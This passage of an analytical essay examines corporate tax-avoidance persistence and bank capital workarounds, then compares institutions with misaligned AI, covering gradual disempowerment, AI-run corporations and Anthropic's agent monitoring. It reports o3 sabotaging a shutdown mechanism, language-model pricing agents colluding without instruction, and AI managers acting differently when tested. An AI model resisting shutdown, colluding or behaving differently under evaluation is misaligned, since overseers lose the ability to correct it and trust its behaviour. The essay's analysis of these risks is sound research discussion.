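The $59 billion was 31–38% of the profit that had passed through the scheme in 2018, so most of the profit stayed abroad. Some of it stayed in Ireland, which had created new tax breaks for patents and software while closing the old scheme. A company could sell software rights held in Bermuda to an Irish subsidiary, which could deduct the purchase price from its profits over several years. For rights bought since October 2017, the deduction can cover up to 80% of the income they produce, so the subsidiary might pay the 12.5% tax on only a fifth of that income,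 an effective rate of 2.5%.

The table compares the options in 2020. It uses Samarakoon's formula for combining the foreign tax with the minimum tax that American companies have owed on foreign profits since 2018. The last column assumes that a company that did nothing would pay the ordinary Irish rate.

| Where the company books the royalties | Combined rate | Saving recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Double Irish, before it closed | 10.5% | – |
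| Ireland, with the largest deduction for purchased rights | 11.0% | 80% |
| Ireland, at the special rate for patent income | 11.75% | 50% |
| Ireland, at the ordinary rate | 13.0% | 0% |
| United States, with the deduction for export income | 13.1% | −5% |

On these figures, bringing the royalties home was slightly worse than doing nothing. The figures are approximate, because a company's real rate depends on deductions and credits that outsiders can't see. The table also doesn't account for OECD guidelines, which since 2017 have required payments for a patent to reflect the work each subsidiary does. This made the American option more attractive, because a company whose engineers are in California can defend Californian profits more easily than Irish ones.

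Companies also chose different replacements. *The End of the Double Irish* (Boller, Luo and Sun, 2024) examines why large American groups with Irish subsidiaries paid less than the standard American rate in 2021–23. The American export deduction explained 38% of the gap for technology companies but only 12% for drug companies, which still reported about 90% of their earnings abroad. Boller and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because drug companies have more factories and equipment abroad, which exempted more of their foreign profit from the American minimum tax.

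Firms in the same industry also responded differently. Google moved its licences to the United States, and the FACT Coalition, a campaign group, calculates that the export deduction saved Google's parent company about $4 billion in 2025. Boller and colleagues found no significant use of the deduction by Apple, which probably gained more by keeping its rights abroad.

Apple's search for a new route is unusually well documented. According to the Paradise Papers, documents leaked from an offshore law firm, Apple's lawyers sent a questionnaire in 2014 asking the firm's offices in Bermuda, Jersey and several other islands what tax an Irish company would owe if its managers worked there. Apple chose Jersey for two of its Irish subsidiaries. Apple later said it had changed its structure to preserve its tax payments to the United States and that the change hadn't reduced its taxes anywhere.

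A few very large companies account for most of the $59 billion, and the effect was no longer significant when Samarakoon used a method that gives less weight to extreme cases, so the typical user may have stayed in Ireland and paid the higher rate. The recovery was also incomplete, since Irish tax receipts rose steeply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Luck of the Irish* calls the end of the Double Irish a boon to Ireland, which collected around €35 billion of corporate tax in 2025.

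### A minimum tax of 15%

When one country closes a tax avoidance scheme, schemes in other countries remain open. The global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, is an attempt to close them all at once. It applies to groups with yearly revenue above €750 million, and countries began to introduce it in 2024.

If a group pays less than 15% in some country, a *top-up tax* makes up the difference. The low-tax country can collect it itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

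The rules exempt some profit in each country where a group has real activity. The exempt amount will eventually equal 5% of the group's payroll there plus 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment. A group with €100 million of profit, €10 million of payroll and €20 million of equipment on a tax-free island would then owe 15% on €98.5 million.

Tax credits leave a wider gap in the top-up tax. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country with a 15% tax and gets a €10 million credit for research. If the credit simply reduces its tax bill, the company pays 5%, and the top-up tax takes back the whole €10 million. But if the country promises to pay any unused credit in cash within four years, the rules count the credit as income. The company's tax is then €15 million on €110 million, or 13.6%, so the top-up is only €1.5 million and the company keeps €8.5 million of the credit.

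Governments have an incentive to offer such credits. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) finds that low-tax countries still compete for companies through incentives designed to work well with the new rules. So some of what looks like persistence by companies is the work of states, which open a new route as they close an old one. The OECD keeps closing these new routes too. Under guidance issued in September 2026, a tax will generally not count toward the 15% if companies owe it only when another country would otherwise collect a top-up (Mondaq, *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework*, 2026).

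A January 2026 agreement exempts American groups from top-up taxes collected by their parent's country or by third countries for financial years that begin in 2026 or later, because the United States has its own minimum tax (EY, 2026). They still owe any top-up tax that a low-tax country charges on profits booked there. Grant Thornton notes that the full rules still apply to them for 2024 and 2025.

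The American minimum tax applies to a group's combined foreign profits, while Pillar Two is calculated separately for each country. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in Germany, taxed at 30%, and €100 million on an island with no tax and no top-up. Under the 2026 rules, the American tax before credits is 12.6% of €200 million, or €25.2 million. The group can credit 90% of its German tax, or €27 million, so it owes no further American tax. A French group in the same position would owe €15 million on the island profit, less any exemption for real activity. If firms persistently pursue low taxes, we should see American groups move profit to such islands from 2026 while other groups don't, and perhaps some companies move their headquarters to the United States.

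The first evidence covers 2024, before the exemption. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD paper, compares groups just above and just below the €750 million threshold. According to WDEZ, the paper found that groups above the threshold paid higher rates, with little sign of an effect on investment or jobs. The OECD estimates that the tax raised €79–109 billion in its first year. So the groups just above the threshold didn't immediately recover all their lost tax savings, but they are the smallest that the tax covers and may be less skilled at tax planning than Apple or Microsoft.

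Early reports suggest that other companies are looking for ways around the global minimum tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes companies that comply but also restructure. Baumgart, Blaufus and Paczkowski's *Expected burdens of the global minimum tax* (2026) found that only 22.5% of firms reported owing the tax. The others may have avoided it, or may never have had much low-taxed profit.

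Companies that stay in havens may also be trying to keep their taxes low. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) relays a report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large tax windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. A company that would pay 15% wherever it went would save no tax by moving, so it would be expected to stay whether it acted out of habit or wanted low tax.

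### How banks held the same risks with less capital

Banks are similarly tempted to get around rules on capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Under the international rules before 2008, a bank with $100 million of ordinary company loans needed about $8 million of capital. Capital is expensive, so banks have a reason to hold the same loans with less of it.

One way was to set up a *conduit*, a separate company that bought loans and securities with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time. Investors lent to it because the bank promised to provide the money if the conduit couldn't renew its borrowing. The bank described this promise as protection against a cash shortage, not bad loans, so from 2004 American rules required only a tenth of the usual capital, or $0.8 million on $100 million.

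Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez examined these conduits, whose borrowing grew from about $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013). The banks had carried the risk throughout. When the assets lost value, they honoured their promises, and only 2.5% of the July 2007 debt had defaulted by the end of 2008.

Acharya and colleagues also found evidence that banks used conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold. Regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on a bank's own books, and banks there generally didn't sponsor conduits. If banks had wanted conduits for some other reason, such as cheaper borrowing, we would expect those banks to have sponsored them too.

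New accounting rules had already partly closed a route for American banks in 2003. The rules, introduced after the energy company Enron collapsed, required many sponsors to put their conduits on their own books. Some banks paid outside investors to bear a small first portion of any losses, which was enough to keep the conduits off the books. In 2004, regulators decided that conduit assets wouldn't count toward the capital requirement even if they were on the books, and conduits began growing again.

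After the crisis, regulators ended that exemption and raised the capital charge for such promises. The conduit market never returned to even half its former size, but the panic of 2007 had scared investors away before the rules changed.

Some banks found other ways to look safer. Benjamin Munyan reported in 2015 that banks from outside the United States cut their borrowing in one American market by about $170 billion at the end of each quarter, then borrowed again. Many of their regulators measured balance sheets only at quarter-end. American banks, which had to report daily averages, didn't make these temporary cuts.

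Other business moved to different firms. Greg Buchak and colleagues (2018) found that non-bank lenders almost doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and they attribute about 60% of that growth to heavier regulation of banks. Banks gave up some of the business, and lenders outside the rules took it. Somebody who looked only at the mortgage market as a whole might conclude instead that the market had found a way around the rules.

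### Firms that leave money behind

Many firms don't seem to pursue low taxes. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (2021), Eric Zwick studied American companies that had made a loss and could claim back tax they had paid in earlier, profitable years. He found that only 37% claimed the refund. A firm that doesn't claim can usually set the loss against future profits instead, but it has to wait, and it gets nothing if it never makes another profit. Zwick found that a simple comparison of costs and benefits couldn't explain why so few firms claimed.

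Large companies also vary a lot in the tax rates they pay. Scott Dyreng, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew (2008) calculated the rates that 2,077 listed American companies paid over ten years, when the standard federal rate was 35%. The average was about 30%. Around a quarter kept their rate below 20%, which shows that low rates were possible, and economists have long wondered why more companies don't achieve them.

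How far firms go to reduce tax depends partly on their other goals. John Graham and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly 600 corporate tax executives, and 69% said that possible harm to the company's reputation was important in deciding against a tax scheme. In 2012, after protests over how little tax it paid in Britain, Starbucks promised to pay about £20 million over two years whether or not it made a profit there.

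Companies may also care more about the profit they report than about the tax they pay. In the same survey, 84% of listed companies said their top managers cared at least as much about the tax rate in the published accounts as about the cash paid. Low tax was clearly not the main goal for 27 companies accused of inventing earnings. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2004) estimate that these companies paid $320 million in tax on profits that didn't exist.

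Individual executives also affect how much tax a firm avoids. In 2010, Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew followed 908 executives who had worked for more than one company. A company's effective tax rate differed by about 11% between the quarter of executives who avoided the least tax and the quarter who avoided the most. Few of these executives were tax specialists, so they probably influenced tax rates by setting targets and budgets for people who were.

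But companies choose their executives, and a board that has decided to cut the company's tax bill may hire someone known for doing so. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) found that after a chief executive left for outside reasons such as death or illness, the company's investment and borrowing changed no more than usual. The study didn't cover taxes, but it suggests that some of the apparent effect of executives comes from how companies choose them.

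### Where the persistence lies

Advisers are the best-supported explanation for smaller firms. Zwick studied cases in which a firm's tax preparer died, moved away or was replaced, and found that firms with a sophisticated preparer were more likely to claim their refund. Much of these firms' pursuit of low taxes therefore seems to come from their preparers.

Advisers also help larger companies find new routes. When Chile tightened its rules on profit shifting, Sebastián Bustos, Dina Pomeranz and colleagues (2022) found no significant fall in multinationals' payments to low-tax countries and no significant rise in the tax they paid. In interviews, advisers described a sharp increase in demand for their services. Gidron and colleagues cite this study as one of several in which stricter enforcement mainly increased the activity of tax professionals. But the companies paid for the advice, which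 suggests that they already wanted to keep their taxes down.

Competition explains less, because a tax on profit selects only weakly among firms. It takes a share of what a company earns, so it can't by itself turn a profit into a loss. A company with a lower tax bill can invest more and buy its rivals, but only over many years, whereas the Double Irish groups redirected $59 billion of royalties in a single year.

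In the largest multinationals, persistence in avoiding tax seems to come mainly from the firm itself rather than from particular executives or advisers. Apple began using a form of the Double Irish in the late 1980s. It had five chief executives between then and 2020, and it kept its Irish arrangements under all of them, adapting them when the rules changed. Companies like this have permanent tax departments, whose staff, budgets and targets can outlast any one executive or adviser. Executives probably influence how hard the department tries, and advisers supply many of the schemes.

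This conclusion depends on a few famous companies, and a better test would separate the four explanations. Researchers would need a case in which a route closed soon after some of the firms using it had lost an executive or adviser for unrelated reasons.

| Where the persistence lies | What should happen when the route closes |
|---|---|
| The firm | It recovers most of the saving even with a new finance director and new advisers |
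| Its executives | It recovers less after losing an executive who avoided a lot of tax, and that executive's next company recovers more |
| Its advisers | Clients of the same adviser adopt the same new scheme, and firms that have lost their adviser recover little |
| Competition | Each firm stays at the higher rate, but firms with lower rates take its customers |

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 because of its work for Enron, and its clients had to find new auditors and often new tax advisers. In 2004, Congress closed a group of leasing schemes that many large companies had used to cut their tax. If Andersen's former clients recovered as much of the lost saving as other users did, the firms themselves were probably driving the search for new ways to cut tax. A much smaller recovery would mean that the search probably depended on their advisers.

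## Are institutions like misaligned AI systems?

A company that keeps its tax low even when the law or its chief executive changes resembles the kind of AI system many researchers fear, one that keeps pursuing its goal after people try to stop it. Researchers call an AI system *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what people want from it. Several writers have argued that large companies have long been misaligned in this sense.

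### The case for the analogy

Elon Musk imagined an AI system that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology companies already behave this way. The machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal justifies the harm it causes. Chiang thought companies lack it too, because the market gives their managers no reason to use the insight they have.

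In a talk the same year, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross called companies old, slow AIs. He added that instead of making what people want, a company may try to get money by changing regulations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of fossil fuel companies, whose objective leaves out climate damage. He thinks they have outwitted the rest of humanity.

Together, these writers claim that a company pursues profit as a proxy for being useful, outperforms any individual, and resists correction. The proxy can clearly go wrong, because a bakery chain's accounts look the same whether it makes more money by baking better bread or by closing the only bakery in a small town. Resistance to correction is well documented for a few of the largest multinationals, which found new ways to reduce their tax when old ones were closed. But many other firms leave tax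 savings unclaimed, so resistance to correction isn't a trait of companies in general.

Christian List drew a more cautious comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that group agents and some AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that can make a difference to the social world, although groups are built from people and rules and AI systems from electronics. This parallel doesn't require companies to be misaligned or cleverer than people. When a company causes harm for which no individual is clearly to blame, one legal solution is to hold the company itself responsible. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. He also thinks such systems might qualify for limited legal rights, as companies do, but considers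 the case for a stronger moral status very hypothetical unless they become conscious.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the analogy. Some, like Chiang, think we should worry about companies instead of imaginary machines. Others think advanced AI is no new danger because we have lived with companies for centuries. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejects both views. Even if companies do great harm, it doesn't follow that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would be harmless or is unlikely. And having lived with companies for centuries isn't evidence that they are safe. The East India Company governed Bengal in 1770, when a famine killed millions of people, and it went on collecting taxes. If companies, which are slow agents made of people, can do that, the analogy is a reason to worry more about fast agents.

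### What companies can't do

On Arbital, Yudkowsky goes through the properties that would make an AI system dangerous and asks whether companies have them. He wrote this before language models could do much office work, so some of his answers may be out of date.

Companies are far better than individuals at work that many people can do side by side. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's best. But extra people help much less when a task needs one train of thought. Microsoft could have picked its strongest Go player to compete in 2010, but thousands of colleagues wouldn't have made that player much stronger. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

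This limit applies only to the people in a company. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Google achieved this by building a single system that could work out the moves itself, not by finding a better way to combine the ideas of its staff.

Yudkowsky also asks whether companies are *efficient*, meaning that people can't predict their errors or see better strategies than the ones they use. A large company's share price comes close to being efficient, since anyone who could predict an error in it could make money, but the company itself doesn't. Its share price often falls as soon as it does something stupid. Evidence on firms' choices supports him, since economists could find better prices for food chains and better bids for most Texas power companies than the ones the firms chose.

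In Yudkowsky's view, companies also don't meet the conditions for consistently maximizing expected utility, because the people in them don't. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of personal legal liability. Contradictory votes can make a board even less coherent, although its choices may remain fairly predictable.

An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it still exists, so a capable agent has a reason to protect itself. Companies protect themselves only some of the time. Directors may lobby for a bailout one year and the next year sell the company to a rival that will absorb it. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown more directly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instruction was to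 let "the machine" shut down rather than "yourself", so the result depends partly on what the model treats as itself.

Companies also have to deal with rivals, governments and customers who think as fast as they do, and the law can punish the people inside them. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while the shareholders would collect most of the gain. Tobacco companies have done terrible things, but their employees would still object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. There are no employees to object in the standard hypothetical example of misaligned AI, in which a machine turns everything within reach into paperclips.

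### Companies that improve their own thinking

According to Arbital, companies show little interest in fundamentally improving how they think. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, where staff could bet on whether a product will launch on time. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Companies also can't redesign their employees' brains, which limits how much they can improve by reorganizing staff.

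AI laboratories have become an exception. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level Claude would work without human involvement, but Anthropic said it hadn't reached that level in any area the company measured.

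Anthropic took these measurements itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype built from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Another reason for caution about Anthropic's accounts of its automation is that METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that the survey on model use in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', so outsiders may soon be able to check more.

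The same month, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26%. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole would then go only

1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process nobody has speeded up limit the speed of the whole. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, but people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

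Yudkowsky's claim no longer holds for AI laboratories, and his own explanation shows why. Software now does part of a laboratory's thinking, and the laboratory can retrain it. METR adds that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so the absence of full automation isn't very reassuring. Most other companies are still much as Yudkowsky described them. A bakery that rents Claude gets a better assistant when Anthropic releases one, but it can't improve the assistant's underlying abilities itself.

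His claim that companies are no faster than the people in them is weakening too. He argued that ten people can't finish one person's train of thought in a tenth of the time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any moment in August, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month, or over 370 a second. Software checked every action before the agents took it. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reached a person.

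### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Many of Arbital's reassurances depend on companies being made up of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over most of those people's work.

They think that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need people's work, which gives people a large influence that is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms have to offer wages people will accept and goods people want. If AI did the work, people would no longer get this power from wages, and a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive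 to represent its citizens.

States that rely on oil revenue are the closest existing test of how a state behaves when it depends less on its people. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, as we would expect if governments listen to the people they tax. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data covering many decades, found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian. Even an oil state needs soldiers, clerks and doctors, so neither result is strong evidence about a state that could do without them.

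The argument doesn't require any institution to want to be rid of people. Selection between firms could be enough. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, models selection in firms that mix people and AI agents with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it says

*w̄* × Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*, *π*) + E[Cov within firms].

Here, *π* is the share of a firm's decisions that AI makes, *w* is the firm's growth factor, and bars denote averages. The last term covers selection inside firms, for instance if managers who rely on AI get promoted.

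Suppose that half of an industry's output comes from firms that leave 20% of their decisions to AI and don't grow. The other half comes from firms that leave 80% to AI and grow by 10% a year. If no firm changes the share it leaves to AI, the last term is zero. Dividing the covariance, 0.015, by the average growth factor, 1.05, gives about 0.014, so AI's share of the industry's decisions rises from 50% to 51.4% in the first year. It reaches 63% after ten years.

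The example assumes that firms with less human control grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because they think AI will eventually make better and faster decisions, but such firms may not grow faster while people are still needed to catch AI's mistakes. Selection can also be slow. For decades, football coaches kept kicking on fourth downs when going for it would have given them a better chance of winning.

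### Who controls a large organization?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that this process would disempower everybody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI systems invest for them. He agrees that most people might lose their influence, but if AI systems do what their owners want, he sees little reason for the "dozens of people controlling these entities" to compete until they lose control themselves. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

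Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. In this scenario, people come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks, and those who object use AI less and fall behind. He found this case more convincing than he had expected.

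Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that nobody controls a state or a large company in the way Davidson supposes. The person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. The British tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. AI systems that work for a government might likewise serve the state rather than the people who head it. Others object that English kings noticed they were losing power, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

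The evidence on executives gives each side some support. Replacing a chief executive who had died or fallen ill made little difference to a company's investment, so perhaps the job determines much of what its holder does, though chief executives may make the usual investments because they agree with them. But executives seem to influence how much tax their companies pay, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. None of this shows what leaders would do if they believed they were about to lose everything.

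The arguments depend on institutions' goals to different degrees.

| Claim | Does the institution need a goal? | What would competition do by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies resist correction (Chiang, Stross, Russell) | Yes, since a firm with only habits would drop a banned scheme and stop there | It could move business to firms outside the rules, as it did with American mortgages |
| Law can hold groups and AI systems responsible (List) | Yes | Nothing |
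| Institutions serve people less as they need them less (Kulveit and colleagues) | No | Enough, if firms with less human control grow faster |
| Leaders would stop the process (Davidson) | No, but the leaders need goals and a way to agree | It would make agreement harder |
| Leaders serve the organization (the reply) | Yes, unless something removes leaders who don't | It could remove them, by ruining their firms |

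Davidson's disagreement with the paper is therefore partly about facts we could check. The reply to Davidson is stronger if an institution's behaviour hardly changes under new leaders, even on matters where they want something different. Davidson's objection is stronger if rivals rarely punish leaders who depart from the most competitive course.

### How the tests would change in a firm run by AI

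The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In such a company, the remaining people's goals should better predict what it does, especially if one of them owns it. That is closer to the concentration of power Davidson expects than to a company with goals of its own.

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a company that people own but AI systems run, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*. They propose it because a fine deters an AI agent only if it falls on the right one, and an agent may consist of dozens of copies and subagents that vanish when the job is done. An A-corp would have its own money, contracts and computing power. One AI manager would start with a digital key to all of it and could give others limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100.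 The law would treat anything done with those permissions as the A-corp's own act.

The manager would then have good reason to share wide powers only with AI systems that have the same goals. If it misjudged them, they could spend the A-corp's money on their own projects, and an A-corp that ran out of money couldn't pay for the computing power to run its managers. Arbel and colleagues conclude that incentives and selection will turn A-corps into coherent agents with stable goals. Their argument is theoretical, and the evidence from human firms is mixed. Human firms also have reasons to choose managers carefully, yet many keep making expensive mistakes without going bankrupt.

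If three copies of one AI model replaced the bakery chain's directors, they would probably rank the sites for a new shop identically, so their votes couldn't form a cycle. But copies can have different goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Even copies with the same instructions may compete if each has the goal of being the one that helps the user. An A-corp would do better on coherence only if its managers' goals agreed, and a researcher couldn't infer that just from knowing they were copies.

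On the prediction tests, profit should predict a chain's prices better if an AI manager runs the chain and wants profit. The manager could work out the best price for soup in every store, which the food chains didn't do. But Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers, and these may differ from its owner's. A researcher would have to try other goals, such as the A-corp's growth or its stock of computing power. Years of good profits wouldn't show which goal it has, because an A-corp needs money for almost any goal. The owner could test for other goals by paying out all the spare cash as dividends and seeing whether the managers look for ways to keep it.

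Experiments like this would be much easier with A-corps than they are now with human companies, which nobody can run twice. A researcher could copy an A-corp's managers, give each copy a different tax law, and close a different route for each. This would supply the alternative policies that MEG needs and the interventions that Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires. Arbel and colleagues have already built a simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch language models respond. The main difficulties would be managers that behave differently when they recognize a test, and rivals that the researcher can't copy.

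Competitors might also use the same AI system. Suppose two flour mills let copies of one system set their prices. Each copy could predict that the other will reason as it does, and so keep its price high. A model that treats the two mills as one profit-seeker might then predict their behavior better than a model of either mill alone. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI agents built on language models quickly learned to keep prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, without instructions to collude. The right boundary for the test might then be drawn around all the firms that use the same AI system, rather than around one firm or the whole industry.

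Arbel and colleagues also answer the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that somebody will receive the profits from automation anyway, that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and that people could still vote to limit what A-corps may do. This answer depends on states continuing to respond to voters whose work and taxes they no longer need, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.
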